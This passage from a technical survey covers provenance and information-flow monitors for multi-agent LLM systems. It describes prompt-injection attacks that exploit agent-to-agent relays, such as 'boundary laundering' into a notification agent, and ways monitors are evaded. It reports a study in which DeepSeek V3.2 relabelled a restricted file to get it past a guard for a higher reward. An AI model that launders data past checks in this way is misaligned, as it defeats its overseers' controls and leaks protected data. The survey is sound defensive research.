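DependsOn(x, y) :- UsedDirectly(x, y).
DependsOn(x, z) :- UsedDirectly(x, y), DependsOn(y, z).

Deny(p) :- PublishToWeb(p), DependsOn(p, s), ReadFromHR(s).
```

If we leave out the messages in between, post 2 used the digest, the digest used the analysis, and the analysis used the HR records. The first line establishes that the analysis depends on the records. The second extends this dependency to the digest and then to the post, and the last denies the post. Posts 1 and 3 have no link to the records, so the rule doesn't apply to them.

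The second line is recursive, because it uses DependsOn to define DependsOn. Without recursion, the author would have to write out a fixed number of links:

```
Deny(p) :- PublishToWeb(p), UsedDirectly(p, x),
           UsedDirectly(x, y), UsedDirectly(y, s), ReadFromHR(s).
```

This rule catches post 2, but if the company adds a proofreading agent, the chain becomes one link longer and the rule misses the post. No finite list of such rules covers chains of every length. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Amazon's policy language Cedar cannot follow links in a graph. Rego, another common policy language, has a built-in reachability function but does not let policy writers define recursive relations. Datalog allows recursive relations and still guarantees that every evaluation finishes, which matters when an agent has to wait for the answer.

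The recursive rule computes a transitive closure, as P* did for the permitted hops. P* covers every flow that could happen under the policy, but the graph records only those that did, so a check on the graph can block one post and leave the newsletter's route to the web open.

A plain log of the morning would show only that post 3 came after the HR query, not whether the post used the HR data. The problem gets worse when several agents work at the same time and their entries mix.

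The guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the graph includes every relevant dependency. Code that opens its own network connection may bypass the monitor. A missing dependency can let data leak, and the monitor can block harmless actions if the graph includes unnecessary dependencies.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the monitor on several kinds of policy. The smallest test had five trials with GPT-4.1-mini, in which an injected instruction told the agent to send secret files to an outsider. An agent whose only safeguard was a prompt forbidding such leaks sent the files every time. None of the three monitored set-ups sent them, and all three still sent the harmless email they had been asked to send.

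Another test used a system of agents that looks for links between drugs and health problems. Each agent must get a supervisor's approval before it queries the US Food and Drug Administration's drug labels. Agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without the monitor, and none with it. The answers were correct in every trial, with or without the monitor.

In customer-service tasks, the February version raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%. In the later evaluation, which used three models, task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. Blocking a request can help an agent finish its task because the monitor explains each refusal and the agent can correct the request.

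The monitor enforced two policies on the same GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test Fides and CaMeL. The Fides policy rejects consequential calls once untrusted text has entered the context. The provenance policy checks whether the user requested the effect and whether the target came from an acceptable source. All the set-ups in the table also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

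| Set-up | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Monitor with the Fides policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Monitor with the provenance policy | 62.5% | 0.9% |

Both policies used the same graph, so the 29.3-percentage-point difference comes from their rules. The test left out the hidden variables that Fides normally uses to keep untrusted text out of the context, so it understates what the full system can do. Even under the better policy, the agent completed about a quarter fewer tasks.

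### When nobody has labelled the data

All these designs need someone to mark the HR store as sensitive in advance. *SafeFlow* uses a language model for much of this work. It reads the user's request and attaches labels from a fixed list of seven, which covers protected sources, risky actions and attempts to override instructions. Ordinary code passes the labels along with messages and delegated tasks. The model then summarises the evidence at each step in a fixed format. The system holds irreversible actions until it has checked the assembled trace against fixed rules.

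The model can supply evidence but cannot remove a label or approve an action. For a given model output, the same trace always gets the same verdict. The protection still depends on how the model interprets the situation. If it doesn't recognise a table of average pay as sensitive, the rules have no protected source to connect with post 2.

Across four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. Completion of harmless tasks fell from about 95% to 91%. The benchmarks cover prompt injection and harmful requests, so they do not test accidental leaks like the one in the newsletter.

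Two further experiments support following data across agents. When only three of the seven labels carried over from one step to the next, attack success rose to 22.8%. When the model could use only local evidence to reconstruct each step, SafeFlow recovered the path from source to sink in 63.5% of harmful workflows, compared with 89.2% when it could use everything upstream. Attacks designed to hide that evidence succeeded in 20.9–24.5% of cases, and one way of rewording harmful requests succeeded in 32.3%.

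In *OpenAgentFlow*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to recover missing connections by matching values. In their example, which resembles the newsletter, an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent puts the result in a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. The monitor stores sensitive values that pass through the tools it controls and checks later actions for them. It can detect a phone number from an address book in a calendar note or an email, even if a different agent wrote the note or email.

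On 1,220 cases derived from AgentDojo, the system caught 96.59% of unsafe actions and interfered with 1.96% of safe ones. Matching works best when data stays unchanged. For example, a summary that reports only average pay may contain none of the stored figures, so the system would have to rely on its later checks, which assess meaning.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

Agents also pass each other instructions, which can contain untrusted data. CaMeL prevents this inside a single agent by having a model write the plan before it sees any untrusted data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the protection can fail when one CaMeL agent calls another.

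In their example, an orchestrator requests information on job applicants from a database agent, summarises it, and sends a notification agent a request to pass the summary to Julie on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database. The database agent and the orchestrator handle the text as untrusted data, and their plans don't change. But the orchestrator includes the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planning model reads the planted instruction and adds a step that sends an email to an outside address.

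Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that it can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, if agents can pass on results in their requests to each other. Protecting each agent separately is therefore not enough.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every request into two parts:

```
separate CaMeL agents:
    notify("Send this summary to Julie: " + summary)

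multi-CaMeL:
    notify("Send the content to the recipient",
           variables = { content: summary, recipient: "Julie" })
```

The receiving agent's planning model can read only the instruction, though it can use the variables by name. An interpreter enforces this separation by rejecting any instruction that depends on a tool's output. It also keeps the record of where each variable came from.

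In tests with five models, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is only about nine successes in 4,745 runs, but all of them involved boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped every one. The applicant example is stronger evidence that the weakness is real.

CaMeL itself accounts for most of the drop in task success. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using separate CaMeL agents reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, separate CaMeL agents reduced it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85.

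The tests used no rules about where data may go, so the results cover injected instructions but not confidentiality. In the newsletter pipeline, passing the HR digest as a variable would not stop post 2, because publishing digests is part of the trusted plan. The company would also need a rule at the publishing tool, which could use the preserved record to trace the digest to HR. The design also assumes that agents form a tree, with each one taking requests from a single parent. Agents that share a memory or write to each other freely need a different arrangement.

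### Which failures each kind of memory catches

Relaying is one of the four ways that acceptable hops can together produce an unacceptable result. The verdicts below follow from each design's rules, assuming the monitor sees every transfer and the sources are labeled correctly.

| What the monitor remembers | Relaying | Losing a label | Combining harmless parts | Splitting a shared limit | Harmless flow it blocks |
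|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current hop only | misses | misses | misses | misses | none in this pipeline |
| One level per session | catches | catches | misses | misses | all press posts after the session has read HR data |
| Permissions for each value | catches | catches | misses, unless a tool's manifest removes permissions | misses | press digests from a conversation that includes HR material |
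| Dependency graph | catches | catches | catches, if a rule names the parts | needs a running total | press digests from a conversation that includes HR material |

The last three designs catch a lost label because the monitor keeps its own record. A reformatting tool may mark its output as "open", but this doesn't lower the session's level, restore a value's permissions or remove a link from the graph.

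Combinations are harder, because session levels and budgets share the limitation of an ordinary lattice: if the two fragments of the access code may each go to the web, so may the complete code. A graph can express the missing rule:

```
Deny(p) :- Send(p), DependsOn(p, x), FirstPart(x),
           DependsOn(p, y), SecondPart(y).
```

Palumbo and colleagues use a rule of this form to stop external emails that depend on both untrusted text and sensitive data. The rule catches the code if an agent joins its parts before sending them, but not if the parts go out in separate messages.

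None of these designs counts disclosures just by following data, so enforcing a shared limit also requires a running total. *APPA* supports this by letting an organisation connect its own trusted components, such as one that adds up spending.

### State, delay and the work of writing policies

A session level takes a small, fixed amount of space however long the session lasts. Budgets need one set per value, and ChainCaps also keeps a graph of data flows to work out which values went into each call. A full event graph grows fastest. If every message depends on all earlier ones, n messages produce n(n − 1)/2 direct links, or 4,950 for 100 messages.

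The checks are fast when ordinary code performs them. ChainCaps adds a median of 0.13 milliseconds per tool call. With 32 agents running at once, the event-graph monitor reached a decision in a median of 0.19 milliseconds. SafeFlow is much slower because it uses a language model, adding an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow.

A refusal can add more time than the check itself. In the drug-safety test, agents that had not requested approval had to request it and try again. The average run time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, and the average cost rose from 5.9 to 7.1 cents.

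Writing the policies is the larger burden, and mistakes there can undo the protection. Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps with tool manifests of different quality. With manifests written by experts, it blocked every attack and the agents completed every harmless task. Manifests written with the help of a checklist blocked 90.9% of attacks without reducing completion of harmless tasks. With naive manifests, ChainCaps blocked only 27.3% of attacks and the agents completed only half of the harmless tasks.

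Schneider and colleagues propose that developers write the policies for their own tools, because they know best what those tools do. But developers also have a reason to be permissive, since they want their tools to run without interruption. A central security team would therefore set the scale and the minimum levels, and audit the results.

Language models can help translate written rules into code. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the requirements. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, reduced the rate of policy violations 26-fold in airline tasks and 4.5-fold in retail tasks. Almost all the remaining violations came from requirements that the translation had missed, which illustrates the need to check translations. In the retail tasks, two missing clauses accounted for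 21 of the 40 violations.

Even a correct rule works only if the monitor can tell what each tool call does. *Tether* (2026) includes an example policy that forbids uploading a file copied from a protected source unless the file has since been rewritten. The policy can express this rule directly if the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files. If the agent has only a general command line, the monitor receives each action as a string of text, and the policy can only approximate the rule.

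## What happens when hop-by-hop and end-to-end checks are tested?

A hop-by-hop check's rules are enough to show, without an experiment, that it approves every step of some forbidden flows. Experiments can show how often language models take those routes without being told to, and whether agents still finish their work under a stricter check. By late 2026 several studies had tried to answer these questions, mostly with invented tasks and with defences the researchers had built themselves.

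### A restricted file and two specialists

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* describes an experiment with three roles, from a research programme called POLIS. Agent A, the only live language model, plans the work for an organisation called Alpha and starts with a restricted file. Agent B is a specialist inside Alpha, and Agent C is a specialist at another organisation, Beta. When Agent A delegates to a specialist with the right skill, ordinary code marks the task complete.

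The file's originating permission, or root policy, prohibits moving it from Alpha to Beta without approval or an authorised sanitisation step. The local guard reads the visible policy, which normally contains the same restriction. An ordinary step such as relabelling can switch the visible policy to "allowed" only in the laundering scenarios.

Agent A has a reason to prefer Beta. Delegating to Beta is worth 10 points, or 9 if Agent A gets approval first. The internal route is worth 10, 8, 5 or 2 points, depending on the scenario. An episode lasts at most six actions, and after a refusal Agent A may try something else.

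The test has 96 cases, covering every combination of six business settings, four payoffs for the internal route and four scenario types. Four models (DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Small 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini) ran every case under six treatments, so each treatment has 384 episodes.

| Treatment | What Agent A knows | What can block an action | Violations | Completed without a violation |
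|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | nothing about the restriction | nothing | 46 (12.0%) | 332 (86.5%) |
| Short prompt | a brief rule about other organisations | nothing | 27 (7.0%) | 349 (90.9%) |
| Detailed prompt | the full rule, including that ordinary transformations do not lift the restriction | nothing | 0 | 365 (95.1%) |
| Provenance prompt | the full rule and the file's root policy | nothing | 7 (1.8%) | 359 (93.5%) |
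| Local guard | that a guard checks the visible policy | a guard that reads the visible policy | 22 (5.7%) | 358 (93.2%) |
| Provenance guard | that a guard checks the file's provenance, and that ordinary transformations keep the restriction | a guard that reads the root policy and any authorised change to it | 0 | 367 (95.6%) |

All 22 of the local guard's failures occurred in its 96 episodes of the laundering scenarios. The provenance guard had no failures in the same 96 cases. It also had the highest completion rate of the six treatments, so it did not gain the extra protection by stopping work.

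DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of the 22 violations. In every laundering episode where the internal route was worth less than Beta, it got the file past the local guard. In one of these episodes, it identified that the current policy blocked the more valuable route, relabelled the file and sent it to Beta. It had not been told to look for a loophole, although its instructions disclosed which permission the guard reads. Mistral Small 4 committed the other four violations, and the remaining two models committed none.

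The experiment's design guaranteed that this loophole existed, so the 22 violations measure how often these four models used it, not how many real systems have one. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 75%, which the average doesn't show. In a smaller follow-up on the cases with the most conflict, the local guard failed in 25.0% of episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 16.7% with Qwen3 235B, which suggests that the problem is not limited to DeepSeek.

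The provenance guard blocked at least one forbidden action in 51 episodes. Agent A then completed the task without a violation in 44 of these and did not complete it in the other seven. The local guard blocked something in 32 episodes, but in eight of them Agent A later completed a forbidden transfer. When a guard blocks one route but leaves another open, the agent may take the open one.

### Why the detailed prompt's zero is a different result

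The detailed prompt, with no guard, also produced no violations in 384 episodes. Agent A never attempted a forbidden transfer under that prompt, whereas under the provenance guard it made such an attempt in 51 episodes, and the guard stopped it each time. Unlike the prompt, the guard works even when the model doesn't comply, as long as every transfer passes through the guard and its record of the root policy is correct.

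Other results from the POLIS study show that a good prompt can fail. In a separate test with three equivalent wordings of each task, the detailed prompt had a violation rate of 1.7%, while the provenance guard still had no violations. The models also committed seven violations when the detailed prompt included the file's root policy, which should have made compliance easier. The detailed prompt's original result of zero violations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, the upper end of its 95% confidence interval. The scenarios also included no injected text arguing against the rule, which could undermine a prompt but not the guard, because the guard doesn't read such text.

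The detailed prompt and the local guard differ in both information and enforcement, so comparing them does not show that prompts work better than code. Agent A's detailed prompt included the rule that summarising, reformatting or relabelling a file leaves its restriction in place. The local guard's instructions omitted this rule and identified the visible policy as what counts. A cleaner experiment would give Agent A the same text throughout and change only the guard.

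### European order data in an American data centre

A relay through several agents is harder to check than a single delegation. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) gives an example from online retail. An order agent sends the personal data of EU customers to a shipping agent, which forwards it to an analytics agent in a US data centre. Company policy requires the data to stay in the EU. A guard on the first hop detects no violation because the data has not yet left the EU. A guard on the second hop has no information showing that the data came from EU customers.

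The GAAT system records where each piece of data came from, how sensitive it is and which agents have handled it. A policy engine can then compare the data's origin with the location of the analytics agent. GAAT can raise an alert, flag the operation, redirect it or cut the agent off, depending on how serious the violation is and how many the agent has committed recently.

Pathak and Jain ran a live five-agent system ten times, with 500 synthetic operations per run. They planted 25 violations in each run and compared GAAT with four other setups.

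| System | Violations prevented | Legitimate operations wrongly acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring dashboard without automatic enforcement | 27.1% | 0.0% |
| Cedar, Amazon's access-policy language | 76.8% | 2.5% |
| Separate checks on each agent, in the style of Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails | 78.8% | 4.2% |
| Central gateway that checks policy | 89.4% | 1.8% |
| GAAT | 98.3% | 0.9% |

The 5,000 operations contain only 250 violations, so 98.3% means about four got past GAAT. The other systems had no access to GAAT's record of where data came from. Pathak and Jain reasonably treat that record as part of their invention, but the comparison therefore does not test GAAT's policy engine against the others on equal terms. Giving the central gateway the same record would show how much of the gain comes from the record alone.

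The planted violations also went beyond the data-residency example to include missing consent, biased outcomes and unauthorised access. A guard on a single agent can catch some of these without a record of earlier steps, so the overall rates do not show how well each system handled flows that become forbidden only after several hops.

GAAT took a median of 8.4 milliseconds to detect a violation and 127 milliseconds to act on it, and 99% of its responses came within 192 milliseconds. These times start at the end of the recorded operation, but Pathak and Jain count a violation as prevented only if the system blocks it before the operation finishes. The two definitions are hard to reconcile unless the record closes before the data moves. The timing matters because stopping an agent after it has sent data abroad doesn't bring the data back. The dashboard's score raises a similar doubt, since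 the dashboard cannot block operations and so should not have prevented any violations.

A second test, on 12,000 records from 48 hours of operation, gave a prevention rate of 99.7%. That figure appears to be calculated from all records, when it should be calculated from violations only. About 37 violations were not prevented, which is 0.3% of the records. If one record in twenty contained a violation, as in the first test, there would have been 600 violations and the prevention rate would be about 94%.

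### Credentials that travel without an attacker

*MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents leak data during ordinary work. A single agent had eight trusted tool servers, including a file system, a database, a web browser and a command line. Nobody tampered with the tools or planted instructions. The agent had permission to make every read and write it needed, so a guard that checked each call against those permissions would have approved them all.

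The researchers placed realistic but fake passwords, keys and other private values in the agent's workspace. They searched its later actions for exact copies of those values. A copy counted as a transfer if the agent had read the value on one side of a boundary and written it on the other, for example by copying it from a web page into a local database.

Some tasks make such a transfer unavoidable. If a user says "Copy everything to project_beta", the agent can't leave out a password without disobeying. But if the user asks for a handover document, the agent can write a useful one without the password. Li and colleagues sorted all 147 tasks by whether the transfer was avoidable before running any of them. This separates risks in the task itself from poor choices by the agent.

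| Model | Transfers, all tasks | Transfers when the task required copying | Avoidable transfers | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.2% | 71.4% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.3% | 81.0% | 13.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.4% | 100.0% | 27.1% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.8% | 84.1% | 36.5% | 71.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 45.2% | 88.9% | 41.3% | 92.2% |

The percentages are calculated separately for runs that required copying and runs that did not. GPT-5.4 made a transfer in 51 of the 63 runs that required copying and in 39 of the 288 that did not. Combining the two groups would overstate how often the model made unnecessary transfers, since the task required most of them.

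The route the data took mattered more than the model. GPT-5.4 made avoidable transfers in 66.7% of the relevant runs that took data from a web page, but in none that only moved data between files. In one task, the agent had to update a database to match a staff directory on an internal website. It read users' access keys from the page and wrote them into the database. Li and colleagues suggest this happens because a web page mixes private values with ordinary content, whereas a database query can leave out the column that holds the keys.

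An "avoidable" disclosure is not always serious. When asked for a status report on a dashboard, GPT-5.4 included the administrator's email address, which counts the same as copying a password. In the main test, nobody had told the agents to leave such values out. But the exact-match method misses secrets that the agent has reworded or encoded. When Li and colleagues had another model review 150 runs that the detector had cleared, it flagged 8% of them for revealing parts of a value or describing a secret, although none contained a complete copy.

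Detailed rules and examples helped some models much more than others. They cut GPT-5.4's avoidable transfers from 13.9% to 0.3%, and it completed as many tasks as before. On a smaller set of runs that also included requested transfers, the same instructions reduced the overall transfer rate from 47.2% to 12.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 50.9% to 26.9% for MiniMax-M2.7. A general reminder about privacy made little difference to either of these two models.

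Li and colleagues also tried a guard that records sensitive values and blocks their later use. In a small pilot of 39 pairs of web-page runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the guard reduced the share of unsafe runs from 79.5% to 51.3%, with no clear change in task completion. In an earlier, less controlled run, some values had entered through a web-fetching tool that the guard did not treat as a source. The researchers have withdrawn a stronger claim, that the guard eliminated unsafe writes for four of the five models, because they had run only one model with it.

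### A fabricated approval

Integrity poses the opposite problem, because a false claim can gain authority as successive agents repeat it. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline to test this in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. A supervisor made of ordinary code passes each task to a researcher, which retrieves and summarises documents. A validator then approves or rejects the proposed action, and an executor carries out approved actions on a database of email records.

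The executor can apply two checks of its own. One requires a signed approval that is valid for one task and one use. The other looks up whether the policy permits the action on the data it would affect. This policy check never reads the retrieved documents, so a persuasive document can't influence it. The test used 60 tasks, 24 of them forbidden, and repeated them three times with one model, Gemma 4.

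In one condition, the researcher retrieved a document that falsely claimed the task already had approval, and passed a summary to the validator. Even with the executor's checks switched off, the validator approved none of the forbidden tasks. But it also became overly cautious and rejected 59.3% of the legitimate ones. With the checks on, it rejected 49.1%. The checks run only after the validator approves a task, so they cannot explain this drop, which probably reflects the large variation between runs.

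The executor's checks mattered in the other condition, where the researchers replaced the validator with a routine that held the signing key and forged every approval. The checks blocked every forbidden action, all of which went ahead without them, and still let all the legitimate tasks run. Safin and colleagues then tried each check alone in a single round of 60 tasks. The policy check stopped every forbidden action, but the signature check stopped none because the compromised validator could sign its own approvals. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a healthcare workflow, where a party with the shared key could alter the authority it passed on and still produce valid evidence.

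Safin and colleagues first got the perfect score with a policy derived from the same labels they used to grade the tasks, so the policy could not be wrong. They got the same containment when they repeated the test with a handwritten list of permitted actions, but the same team had written both the list and the labels, and the two agreed on all 60 tasks. The experiment shows that a correct policy at the last step can contain a compromised reviewer, but it doesn't show how easily a company could write such a policy.

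The executor ignores what earlier agents claim and decides again from the action itself, without tracing where the data came from. This is enough when an action is forbidden regardless of what led to it, such as deleting records outside an agent's remit. It would not keep the HR digest out of the newsletter, since that post is forbidden only because of where the digest came from.

The validator's wrongful rejections fell from 49.1% to 7.4% when an extra model removed claims of prior approval from the researcher's summary before the validator read it. The validator then approved 4.2% of the forbidden tasks, up from none, but the executor stopped them all, so a reviewer can be less strict when an independent check follows it.

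### Comparisons that change only the check

Most of these experiments compare complete systems that differ in several ways at once, but *Deny Without Disabling* kept the proposed action, the data and the policy fixed and changed only how much the reviewer could examine. The test included 480 proposals to release a forbidden value that agents had assembled from fragments. A reviewer that examined the fragments one at a time allowed 413 of them, and a reviewer that examined the fragments together allowed none. Examining the fragments together didn't block any additional authorised releases, as both reviewers allowed the same 459 of 480.

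The researchers made sure that each fragment would pass by itself, so the 413 failures reflect a weakness they set up in advance, as in POLIS. When models wrote the messages themselves, the final agent assembled a forbidden value in only 3 of 60 cases, and the combined review blocked all three. However, the combined review needs a usable record of which fragments belong together. In a test with 16 agents, 15 of which held part of the value, the reviewer could not connect the parts in 19 of 168 cases. All the parts were present, but the system blocks only values it can identify, so it let those proposals through.

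A simpler check sometimes reduces leaks just as much as a more complex one. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes 450 workflow runs of a system that limits what one agent may delegate to another. Unrestricted agents leaked data at a rate of 73%. The new system, label tracking and a plain allowlist (a fixed list of what agents may do) each reduced this to 20%. The allowlist cannot handle some rules that the new system can, such as withdrawing a permission later. A monitor on the output stopped every leak, but the agents then completed only 20% of harmless tasks.

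A high score can also be the result of an easy benchmark. In *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, Wu and Gong (2026) tested a system that passes labels between departments' agents. They measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of violations caught, and is 1 for a perfect system. The system scored 0.95, against 0.85 for a filter based on prompts. But 160 of the 200 scenarios are violations, so a system that blocked everything would score 0.89. The drop to 0.53 when the labels no longer travelled with the data is more informative.

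Checks on single steps can fail before any data moves. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a paper by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues for a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), tested 14 enterprise scenarios. In 71% of them, the plan violated policy even though every subtask passed its own screening.

In most of these studies, including those of ChainCaps and SafeFlow, the people who built the defence also designed or ran its tests. The evidence is also limited because POLIS and MCPHunt tested only models older than the leading systems of late 2026. Newer models may follow rules more reliably, but being better at the task does not guarantee this. In MCPHunt, MiniMax-M2.7 completed the most tasks and also made the most avoidable transfers.

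A more realistic test would follow an agent through a whole workflow that includes a database, a document collection, tools, memory and messages to other agents, all under one stated privacy policy. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, found no benchmark that does this.

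## Do restrictions survive delegation and transfer between organisations?

When one agent hands work to another, it can pass on authority, such as permission to call a tool, as well as data. Authority should shrink at each hop, because the receiving agent needs less of it than the agent that assigned the task. A restriction on data should stay in force until someone entitled to lift it does so. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore separates the delegation graph, which records who gave authority to whom, from the provenance graph, which records where content came from and where it can go.

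Suppose an orchestrator may read salary records and email a supplier. It asks a mail agent to order office chairs and gives it only the permission it needs:

```
orchestrator    {read salaries, email supplier}
mail agent      {email supplier}
```

The mail agent cannot open the salary records, but the orchestrator has read them and mentions a salary figure in its instructions to explain the budget. The mail agent copies the figure into the order. Both agents stayed within their permissions, and the only permission the mail agent has is the one it needs for the job.

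*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) accepts this limit in a design for sharing data between organisations. The data's owner sets a ceiling on what a customer's sub-agents may request from the policy service, but the ceiling doesn't restrict what a sub-agent can learn from the agent above it. The design therefore offers least privilege and an audit trail, but "not confinement".

### Credentials that can only narrow

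*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) expresses the rule for authority with sets. A child's capabilities must be a subset of its parent's, so along a chain of agents s₁ to sₖ

Cap(sₖ) ⊆ … ⊆ Cap(s₂) ⊆ Cap(s₁).

An attacker who takes over the last agent gains no permission that the first agent lacked. ChainCaps applies the same rule, that permissions can only shrink, to each piece of data, so it could stop the salary email, which a rule about agents cannot stop.

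An attenuated credential enforces the rule for agents. Its holder can add restrictions but cannot remove any. A well-known type is the macaroon, introduced in 2014. The issuer uses a secret key K to compute a code for the credential with HMAC, a keyed hash function. Each added restriction, or caveat, produces a new code, with the previous code as the key:

```
code0 = HMAC(K, identifier)
code1 = HMAC(code0, "email only")
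code2 = HMAC(code1, "supplier only")
```

The orchestrator gives the mail agent the identifier, both caveats and the last code, code2. A service that knows K can recompute the codes and check the request against every caveat. The mail agent can add a third caveat, but to remove the second it would need code1, which it cannot feasibly work out from code2. *AIP* (2026) points out that under OAuth, the most widely used authorisation framework, only the central server can narrow a token.

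Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, found no built-in limits on delegated authority in three popular agent frameworks. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three is presented as an authorisation system. The Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules tie each token to one server but do not narrow the token's authority at each delegation.

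Dantuluri and Sundi also simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could perform all of them with its parent's token, but only 1.5 on average with a narrowed one. That 1.5 is the average number of actions a simulated task needed, since the narrowed token permits exactly those actions. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind.

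*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that narrowed credentials alone cannot enforce a shared limit either. The system also needs a record of what agents have already done.

### Bounded Agents and prohibited combinations

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, combines narrowing permissions with such a record. An agent's scope has four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the pairs of action types that may not both occur in a session (X). When an agent delegates, the system combines its scope with the scope allowed for the new agent's role:

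S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Permissions can only shrink, and prohibitions can only accumulate.

Budgets limit quantities such as the number of irreversible actions and the total potential damage. A child inherits the amount its parent has used, so if the parent has used 6 units out of 10, the child has 4 left. Muruaga proves that the resources a child can still affect are always a subset of those its parent can affect. The proof compares each child only with its parent, so siblings could still exceed the budget together unless they share one count.

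For the chair order, X could contain the pair "read confidential data" and "send outside". Because the monitor keeps one action history for the whole session, it would block the mail agent's email once the orchestrator had read the salaries.

The composition theorem generalises this example. Suppose every prohibited outcome requires both action types in at least one pair listed in X. Then no sequence of allowed actions can produce a prohibited outcome, because once one action in the pair is in the history, the monitor will refuse any agent's request for the other.

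The theorem depends on three stated assumptions:

1. X covers every prohibited outcome.
2. The monitor decides requests one at a time, even when several agents are working.
3. X does not change during the session. The user's declared task may exempt some pairs, but only before the session starts.

The monitor must also categorise each action correctly. In one benchmark, the rule did not cover two data-export tools because the classifier had labelled them "write".

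Muruaga tested the first assumption on InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. With a complete X, the monitor blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks. With one pair missing from X, 39.9% of them succeeded. In a second group of attacks, a single permitted action does the damage, so there is no pair to detect, and the monitor let through 60.4% even with a complete X.

On AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results did not depend on whether the model would resist the attack. Success rates for attacks that send data out fell from 75–100% to zero in all four domains. Rates fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as adding false calendar events. In separate tests of usefulness, task completion dropped by 13.9 percentage points, or 8.6 when a simulated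 person could approve high-impact actions.

A history of action types, like a single sensitivity level for the whole session, doesn't record which data went into which message, so the monitor also blocks a chair order that mentions no salaries. The pairs also apply in either sequence, so if the mail agent sends the chair order first, the orchestrator can no longer read the salaries in that session. Muruaga describes the method as a coarse form of taint tracking.

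The monitor's history also ends with the session. In one of Muruaga's tests, an agent read data in one session and sent it in another, and the monitor allowed both actions. The same could happen between organisations, because a receiving company that runs the work in its own session would start with an empty history.

### DelegateGuard ties data to a purpose

*DelegateGuard* writes data labels into the delegated permission itself. In its main example, a user wants a summary of a confidential contract, and the orchestrator delegates the formatting. Text hidden in the contract asks for some of the clauses to go to an outside web address. The two agents hold these grants:

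| | Orchestrator | Formatting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | summarise the contract | format the summary |
| Data labels | confidential contract | confidential contract |
| Operations | read, transform, transmit, delegate | transform, transmit |
| Sinks | reply to the user, internal | reply to the user |

A grant also names its holder and limits further delegation. The monitor allows an action only if every part of the grant permits it and nobody has revoked that grant or any grant above it. The formatting agent can therefore return the summary to the user, but it cannot send anything to the web address or create another agent that can. If the user cancels the task, the formatting agent loses its authority too.

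The same system would stop the salary email if the mail agent's grant omitted the salary label. A broad grant could still let the email through, because the monitor checks labels and sinks separately. For example, a grant that lists salary and press data, and both internal and public sinks, also permits sending salary data to a public sink. The company can prevent this by issuing a separate grant for each purpose, so that any grant covering salary data lists only internal sinks.

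The test design guaranteed some of the perfect results. In the basic test, the monitor blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 harmless actions. Every attack used a sink outside the grant, tried to widen a grant or relied on a revoked one, so any correct implementation would have blocked it. The same is true of a run over 517,401 emails from the Enron archive, in which the monitor checked labels and sinks but did not read the text. Such tests can reveal programming errors but do not measure how well the rules resist an attacker who works within them.

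A harder test used 26 attacks, most of them designed to stay within the granted authority. DelegateGuard reduced the number that leaked data from 18 to three. All three occurred in a code-review task whose legitimate output is a publicly visible comment. If a harmless comment and one containing a secret have the same holder, purpose, labels, operation and sink, a monitor that ignores content cannot allow the first without allowing the second. The test also let agents declare their own labels, so a compromised agent could leave one out. In the intended design, trusted data connectors attach the labels.

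The original grant matters just as much. When the researchers added one outside address to it for convenience, 30 of the 45 basic attacks succeeded.

### The current caller and the whole chain

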